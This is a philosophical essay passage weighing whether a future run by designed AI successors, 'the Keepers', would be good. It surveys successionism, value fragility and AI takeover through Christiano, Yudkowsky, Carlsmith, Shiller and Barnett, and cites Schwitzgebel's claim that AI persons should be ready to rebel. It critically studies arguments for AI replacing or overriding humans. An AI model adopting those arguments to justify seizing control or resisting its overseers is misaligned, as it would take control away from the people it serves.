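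But having a view about someone's life doesn't give you the right to run it. A father can think his daughter's marriage is a mistake without being entitled to forbid it. If the Keepers already existed, they might well have a right to live as they pleased. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if we create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and letting them threaten us. But before any successors exist, we have nobody to defer to. We could build the Keepers, or agents who love music, or agents who want only to make paperclips, and we can't decide which to create by adopting a policy of respecting our successors' choices.

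### Four standards

By present human values, the Keepers' future is partly good and partly bad. We would be glad that it has no war, cruelty or loneliness. But most people would think it had lost much of what makes life worth living, and some would say it was hardly worth having. People would disagree about how much these losses matter, since a hermit, for example, may care little for friends. Dale and Saad also point out that some humans are sadists and sociopaths, so it is far from obvious that AI systems should serve human preferences as they are. We can use this standard without thinking it is neutral. Quasi-realists, Street and Harman all allow us to call a future bad from our own standpoint. A realist can treat our values only as evidence, because they might be mistaken.

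Human values after reflection might support a different verdict. If people thought for a very long time about why friendship matters, they might decide that it matters because it lets them count on help and kindness, which the Keepers have. Or they might decide that nothing can replace caring about a particular person. We don't know which, so we can't yet reach a verdict by this standard. For a constructivist who thinks that moral truth is whatever would survive such reflection, the verdict would settle the matter once we had it. A realist would regard it as better evidence than our present opinions. Both have to say which ways of changing one's mind count as reflection, since arguments can mislead people.

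The Keepers' future is very good by their own values. Every metaethical theory can accept that they approve of it. Concluding from their approval that it *is* good requires a form of relativism that judges a way of life by the standards of those who live it. Agent relativism and Agar's species-relativism roughly take this form. Under appraiser relativism, we would still judge the Keepers' future by our own standards.

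Welfare is how well lives go for those who live them, and philosophers disagree about what it is. If it is pleasure, the Keepers do very well, provided they are conscious and feel content rather than just behaving that way. If it is getting what one wants, they also do well, since they don't want friends. If friendship and beauty are good for everyone, the Keepers lack something important even though they will never miss it, but friendship may be good only for creatures like us.

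A realist can say that everyone has reason to care about welfare, whatever they value. Some constructivists, such as Korsgaard, might also be able to defend a standard that binds all rational agents. Without such a view, welfare is just one of the things humans value, so it is part of the standard of human values and can't serve as a separate check on that standard.

| Standard | Verdict on the Keepers' future | What would make the verdict decisive |
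|---|---|---|
| Present human values | Peaceful, but missing much of what matters | A view on which we can only judge from our own standpoint |
| Human values after reflection | Unknown | Constructivism about what is right |
| The Keepers' own values | Excellent | Relativism to those who live the life |
| Welfare | Excellent if welfare is pleasure or getting what one wants, and the Keepers are conscious; worse if everyone needs friends | Realism, or a constructivism that binds all rational agents |

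### Built-in approval

The Keepers' approval doesn't show that their future is good, because it is too easy to obtain. An engineer planning a world in which a trillion agents do nothing but count blades of grass could secure their approval by designing them to love counting grass. She could do the same for a world of constant drudgery, or for one in which everyone stares at a wall. If the inhabitants' approval were the only requirement, all three worlds would meet it, so she couldn't use it to choose between them.

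In *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) considers AI persons who want nothing more than to serve human interests and take the utmost pleasure in it. They would never complain, but only because they were designed that way. He thinks that designing them would be ethically equivalent to creating a master race and a race of slaves. In his view, self-respecting persons should be ready to reject other people's values, and even to rebel violently if they are oppressed enough.

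A defender of the Keepers could say that our approval of our own way of life is no better as evidence, since natural selection, parents and teachers shaped much of what we enjoy. This does give us a reason to distrust our approval. But humans often disapprove of how they live. They leave religions, marriages and careers, and they write books about what is wrong with their societies. When someone could easily have disapproved of her way of life, her approval is some evidence that it is good.

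We could learn more from the Keepers if some of them had tried the alternative. Suppose a thousand Keepers changed themselves so that they could form friendships, lived that way for a century, and then chose to go back. If they remembered both lives clearly, their choice would be some evidence that friendship wasn't good for them. But it wouldn't show that we should make Keepers instead of agents who would flourish with friends. The Keepers' disapproval would be easier to interpret, because if they were miserable and wished nobody had made them, their future would be bad by all four standards.

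### Christiano's good successor

In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), Christiano separates two questions that people easily confuse. One is whether an AI deserves moral concern, for example because it can suffer. The other is whether it would be good if the AI got what it wants. A child who dreams of being a dictator deserves our concern, but we shouldn't help him become one. Christiano worries that compassionate people will go from arguing that we should care about the welfare of AIs to thinking we should be happy with whatever AIs choose to do.

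He thinks the slip is tempting because we compare AIs to children, but he says comparing them to corporations would be just as accurate. Instead of descendants making strange art on distant planets, we could imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and pursuing some odd equivalent of profit. He adds that people may soon build AIs that are very good at *seeming* to deserve sympathy. Anyone who doubted that such an AI should inherit the universe would then look like a moral monster.

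Christiano calls an AI aligned if it tries to do what its operators want. He calls it a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than take a gamble with a 10% chance of human extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction scores 0 and an aligned AI scores 100, the gamble is worth 90, so a good successor's future must score more than 90. Someone who thinks friendship and art make up a quarter of what could be good about the future would give the Keepers 75, and should prefer the gamble. The requirement becomes stricter if extinction is less bad. For example, if extinction scores 20 because another civilisation would eventually use the stars we left behind, as one reader suggested might happen, the gamble is worth 92.

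Aligned AIs are good successors by this definition, because giving them control would not really take it away from us. Christiano thinks an unaligned AI could also be a good successor, and his example is a simulated civilisation. We would simulate a planet like Earth, restarting as often as necessary, until evolution produced intelligent creatures with a civilisation slightly less mature than ours. Then we would show them the real world and hand it over to them.

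If every civilisation did this, each would lose its own planet but receive one from somebody else. Christiano thinks this exchange would be much better than every civilisation accepting a 10% risk of extinction. Some would cheat by keeping their own planet and taking another. But since we would be running the simulation, we could test the creatures first, and hand over control only to those who would do the same for others. If a tenth of civilisations passed, we would have to test about ten on average. Christiano adds that we might be in such a simulation ourselves, with someone testing whether we are nice.

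He calls this plan insane and hopelessly impractical, and offers it only to show that an unaligned successor could be good. His more ordinary argument is that, by the golden rule, if we would want aliens in a similar position to make room for us, perhaps we should be willing to make room for them. He would find this extremely compelling if the AI came from the same range of possible civilisations as we did, but he recognises that real AIs probably would not come from that range.

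Several readers thought the test was harder than it sounds, because we would have to know both that the creatures would hand over their world and that they would check whether their own successors were nice, and so on. Another asked whether the example shows what Christiano wants, since we might trust the simulated civilisation only because we expect evolution to have given it values like ours. In that case it is aligned with us, though nobody designed it to be. Christiano can answer that he uses "aligned" more narrowly, for an AI that is trying to do what we want. But the reader seems right that we are relying on our own values to decide whom to trust.

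The Keepers might well pass Christiano's test, because they are cooperative and would perhaps give up their own world to aliens rather than risk extinction. But passing would not show that their lives were as good as ours. The test selects for fairness between civilisations, and a civilisation can be fair to others without having anything like friendship. A later proposal, *Can we simulate human evolution to create a somewhat aligned AGI?*, is instead about which features of our evolution we would have to copy to get values at least about half as good as what humans would want on reflection. Pair-bonding may be one of them, because it allows romantic love. On a scale where extinction scores 0 and aligned AI scores 100, a future that scores 50 falls well short of what Christiano requires of a good successor.

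Christiano would prefer an aligned AI even if we knew how to build a good successor, because an aligned AI would let us keep thinking before we did anything irreversible. He treats building an unaligned successor as a possible second-best plan.

### How much a future can lose

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, is much more pessimistic. He thinks a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless its goals come reliably and in detail from human morality. He expects readers to call this bigoted and to imagine a galaxy full of beings who are nothing like us but find great value in their own goals. He answers that he would welcome such a galaxy, but claims that we won't get one by accident.

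He supports this with cases in which a mind has all our values but one. A mind without our dislike of repetition might replay a single excellent experience forever. One that cared only about *feeling* that it had made a discovery, or helped a friend, would seek that feeling without doing either. And a mind that didn't value conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them.

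Yudkowsky argues that we can't count on other intelligent minds to get bored as humans do. For most goals, it makes sense to explore for a while, then stick with the best option found. Humans want novelty for its own sake because of how we happened to evolve.

*Losing the Future*, from the same supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives a more general reason. Happiness is probably not the most efficient way to get things done, just as our neurons are not the fastest possible computers and our blood doesn't carry as much oxygen as blood could. We should therefore expect happiness to last only if something wants it for its own sake. The Keepers' contentment may survive if they value it in itself, but if they are content only because contented agents once worked better, they may remove it when they find something more efficient.

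*On the fragility of values* argues that values are fragile only while we are defining them, and fairly robust once we have spelled them out. Suppose that *U* measures everything we care about, and that a future without friendship scores 0 on *U* however good it is otherwise. An AI whose designers forgot friendship would produce a terrible future, because they didn't give it *U*. But suppose they gave it *U* correctly and then added an unwanted goal *W*, which can only score between 0 and 1. Let *x* be the future the AI chooses and *y* the best future according to *U*. Since the AI maximises the total,

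*U*(*x*) + *W*(*x*) ≥ *U*(*y*) + *W*(*y*), so *U*(*x*) ≥ *U*(*y*) − 1.

We lose at most one point, which is trivial if *U* runs into the millions. So leaving something out is more dangerous than adding something harmless. A comment on the post adds that a thing may be plentiful without anyone aiming at it. For example, modern industry produces a great deal of carbon dioxide, though nobody is trying to maximise it. Friendship might likewise survive among agents who didn't value it, if it helped them to cooperate. It didn't survive among the Keepers, presumably because they could cooperate without it.

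The Keepers are also a difficulty for Yudkowsky, because they have lost friendship and art, which most people value very highly, yet their future is not obviously worthless. He can reply that he claimed only that more than one possible loss would destroy all value, not that every loss would. But then we need to know which losses would. The grass-counter's world has almost nothing left that we would want, while the Keepers' world has promises, discoveries and enjoyment, and no suffering. Someone who scores the Keepers' world at 0 must think that none of these is worth anything without friendship or art.

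*Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different value systems lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. The condition of extreme optimisation matters because two people whose values differ slightly can be good neighbours, but if each could rearrange a galaxy, the results might horrify the other. Carlsmith observes that the theoretical arguments for fragility also apply to differences between humans. If they succeed, I may have nearly as much to fear from a future that perfectly suits you as from one that suits the Keepers.

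In his 2024 essays on otherness and control, Carlsmith suggests that we should not think about other agents only in terms of whose values will win. We also care about being nice, respecting boundaries, and living peacefully beside people who want different things. He takes niceness to involve responding directly to what others want. A nice person who woke up in an alien civilisation with the power to kill everyone wouldn't do so merely because the aliens had different values. If a million humans still lived on Earth, we could therefore ask whether the Keepers would leave them in peace to have friends and write novels. Yudkowsky thinks that only humans, or at least only evolved creatures, are nice in this way, and that AIs won't be by default.

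### Replacement and the happiness of machines

The philosopher Derek Shiller defended a more radical view in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If we can make the world significantly better for future generations at a comparatively small cost to ourselves, we have a strong moral reason to do so.
2. We may one day be able to create artificial creatures with whatever physical and mental traits we choose.
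3. Such creatures could have much better lives than future humans would.
4. So we should then arrange for our own extinction, and leave the planet's resources to them.

On this view, the best successors are the ones with the best lives, so we can't tell whether to create the Keepers until we know what a good life is. If a good life consists of pleasure, the Keepers may be ideal. If friendship is part of it, Shiller's argument supports creating artificial creatures who have friends. It would then be a reason to replace humans, but not to give up the things humans value.

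Many people reject the conclusion whatever the successors are like. *Why I am not a successionist* uses "successionist" for people who think we should welcome our replacement by superior beings. Its writer would not sterilise or kill members of his family so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them. Shiller could answer that replacing humanity differs from replacing one's family, and that his argument applies only if the cost to existing people is small. But extinction may not be a small cost, even if nobody dies early, because people care about having descendants and about the future of their languages and cities.

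*It's OK to be biased towards humans* defends a milder form of loyalty. It argues that a book of wonderful theorems would be worthless in an empty universe because nobody could read it. The qualities that make people worth caring about are hard to define, but other beings could have some of them. This seems more generous to the Keepers than the family comparison, because a Keeper can enjoy the theorems even though it feels nothing for the novels.

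In 2024 Matthew Barnett asked what different moral views imply about unaligned AIs. He thinks alignment is clearly worth pursuing for those who value the human species for its own sake, or who care mainly about people alive today. But total utilitarians don't mind whether humans or AIs are happy or get what they want, so Barnett concludes that for them the value of alignment is unclear and plausibly about neutral.

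He rejects the assumption that unaligned AIs would be like mindless paperclip machines. An AI might enjoy making paperclips, and he doesn't see why its desire for a paperclip should matter much less than a person's desire for a luxury watch. Consciousness seems to have evolved separately in humans and octopuses, so it may not be especially rare. AIs learn from human writing, so they will probably share many of our moral concepts. Most humans aren't utilitarians either. For example, they want to preserve natural habitats even where other uses of the land might produce more happiness.

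A total utilitarian's answer depends heavily on how likely the AIs are to be conscious. Suppose a human life is worth 6 and a Keeper's life, if it is conscious, is worth 8. With a 70% chance that Keepers are conscious, the expected value of one is 5.6, so a world of humans is slightly better than one with the same number of Keepers. If the resources that support one human can support two Keepers, the Keepers' combined expected value is 11.2, compared with 6 for the human. *Moral extension risk* takes this reasoning further. If we count the welfare of all sentient beings, the best possible minds might matter so much that a human life would be worth almost nothing in comparison. Someone who finds this unacceptable has a reason to doubt that total welfare is the only standard.

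Some of Barnett's critics replied that utilitarians should still support alignment because it keeps more options open. If it turns out that unaligned AIs would have wonderful lives, humans could create them later. Barnett answered that this argument assumes humans would choose well, and so favours human values from the start. He added that today's humans will die and be replaced by another generation anyway, so we are only choosing what kind of replacement to have.

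Barnett thinks humans will spend most of their wealth on themselves, and that any happiness this creates in artificial minds will be a by-product. Another reply came from a critic who expected most of the value to come from people who deliberately try to do good. Suppose humans spend 5% of their resources on creating the happiest possible lives, and that this produces a hundred times as much happiness per unit as ordinary consumption. The total happiness is then 5 × 100 + 95 = 595, against 100 for AIs that only consume. If the AIs also spend 5% in this way, the difference disappears. So this dispute is largely about what unaligned AIs would want. In a related discussion, one participant estimated that the universe would be worth 50–90% as much under aliens as under human control, but only 10–30% as much under AIs that seized power. Another found this bizarre because AIs, unlike aliens, learn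 from us.

### Trusting the process

By 2026 some writers recommended choosing successors for how they think instead of what they value. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that we should eventually hand over most high-stakes decisions to AIs that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result, and that this would be much better than locking in our current values. Under this proposal, the AIs should first be aligned, coherent and well tested.

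This is attractive if our present values contain mistakes, as nearly everyone's have in the past. But suppose that the AIs started with values like ours, reflected for centuries, and became the Keepers. A realist who trusted their reasoning would have to consider that friendship and art might never have mattered. A constructivist who identifies what is right with the result of *our* reflection would ask whether the same arguments would have convinced humans. Both would want to know the arguments. If the Keepers could explain them and we found them persuasive, we would have a reason to change our view. If they told us only that we wouldn't understand, we would have to decide how far to trust them, as with the particle accelerator.

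The Keepers' record on questions we can check would also matter. If the same process had corrected errors in our mathematics, and had found flaws in our moral thinking that we recognised once the Keepers pointed them out, we should take its surprising conclusions more seriously. None of this applies to Keepers whose designers simply left friendship out.

### Gradual change in human values

Human values have changed a great deal without any influence from machines, and will probably keep changing. If each generation cared 5% less about friendship than its parents did, nobody would notice much difference between one generation and the next. But after forty generations, or about a thousand years, people would care only 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 13% as much as we do, and after a hundred generations less than 1%. If they lost interest in art at the same rate, our distant descendants would live much as the Keepers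 do.

By our present values, this future is about as bad as the Keepers', and it makes little difference that its inhabitants have human bodies. People who fear the Keepers but not their own descendants may assume that their descendants will resemble them. This is partly reasonable, because future humans will share much of our biology and history, so their values will probably be closer to ours than an arbitrary AI's. But they might still come to believe, as some societies have, that glory lies in war and that they ought to enslave their enemies.

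*Why I am not a successionist* accepts very gradual change, which it compares to our evolution from apes, if each generation endorses the next and nobody is replaced at any particular moment. But even if each generation is happy with its children, the first might be appalled by the hundredth. Each generation also helps to form the values by which the next judges its upbringing, so some of the approval along the chain counts for as little as the Keepers' approval.

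Gradual change does give people time to object. Grandparents can argue with their grandchildren, and a generation that finds its life empty can read old novels and try to recover what it has lost. Reformers have often used old ideas against the customs of their own day. A sudden transfer of power to the Keepers would leave no one to object. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* warns that very stable institutions could make poorly chosen values last, though it also notes that some stability may be needed to preserve humane values and institutions such as liberal democracy. A slow change could become just as permanent if people at some point gave such institutions the power to prevent further change.

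The causes of the change matter as well as its speed. If people gave up friendship because they had found something else and could explain to us why it was better, we might come to agree with them. If they gave it up because companies sold them artificial companions that were less trouble, we would have reason to think they had made a mistake, even if the change took a thousand years and nobody complained.
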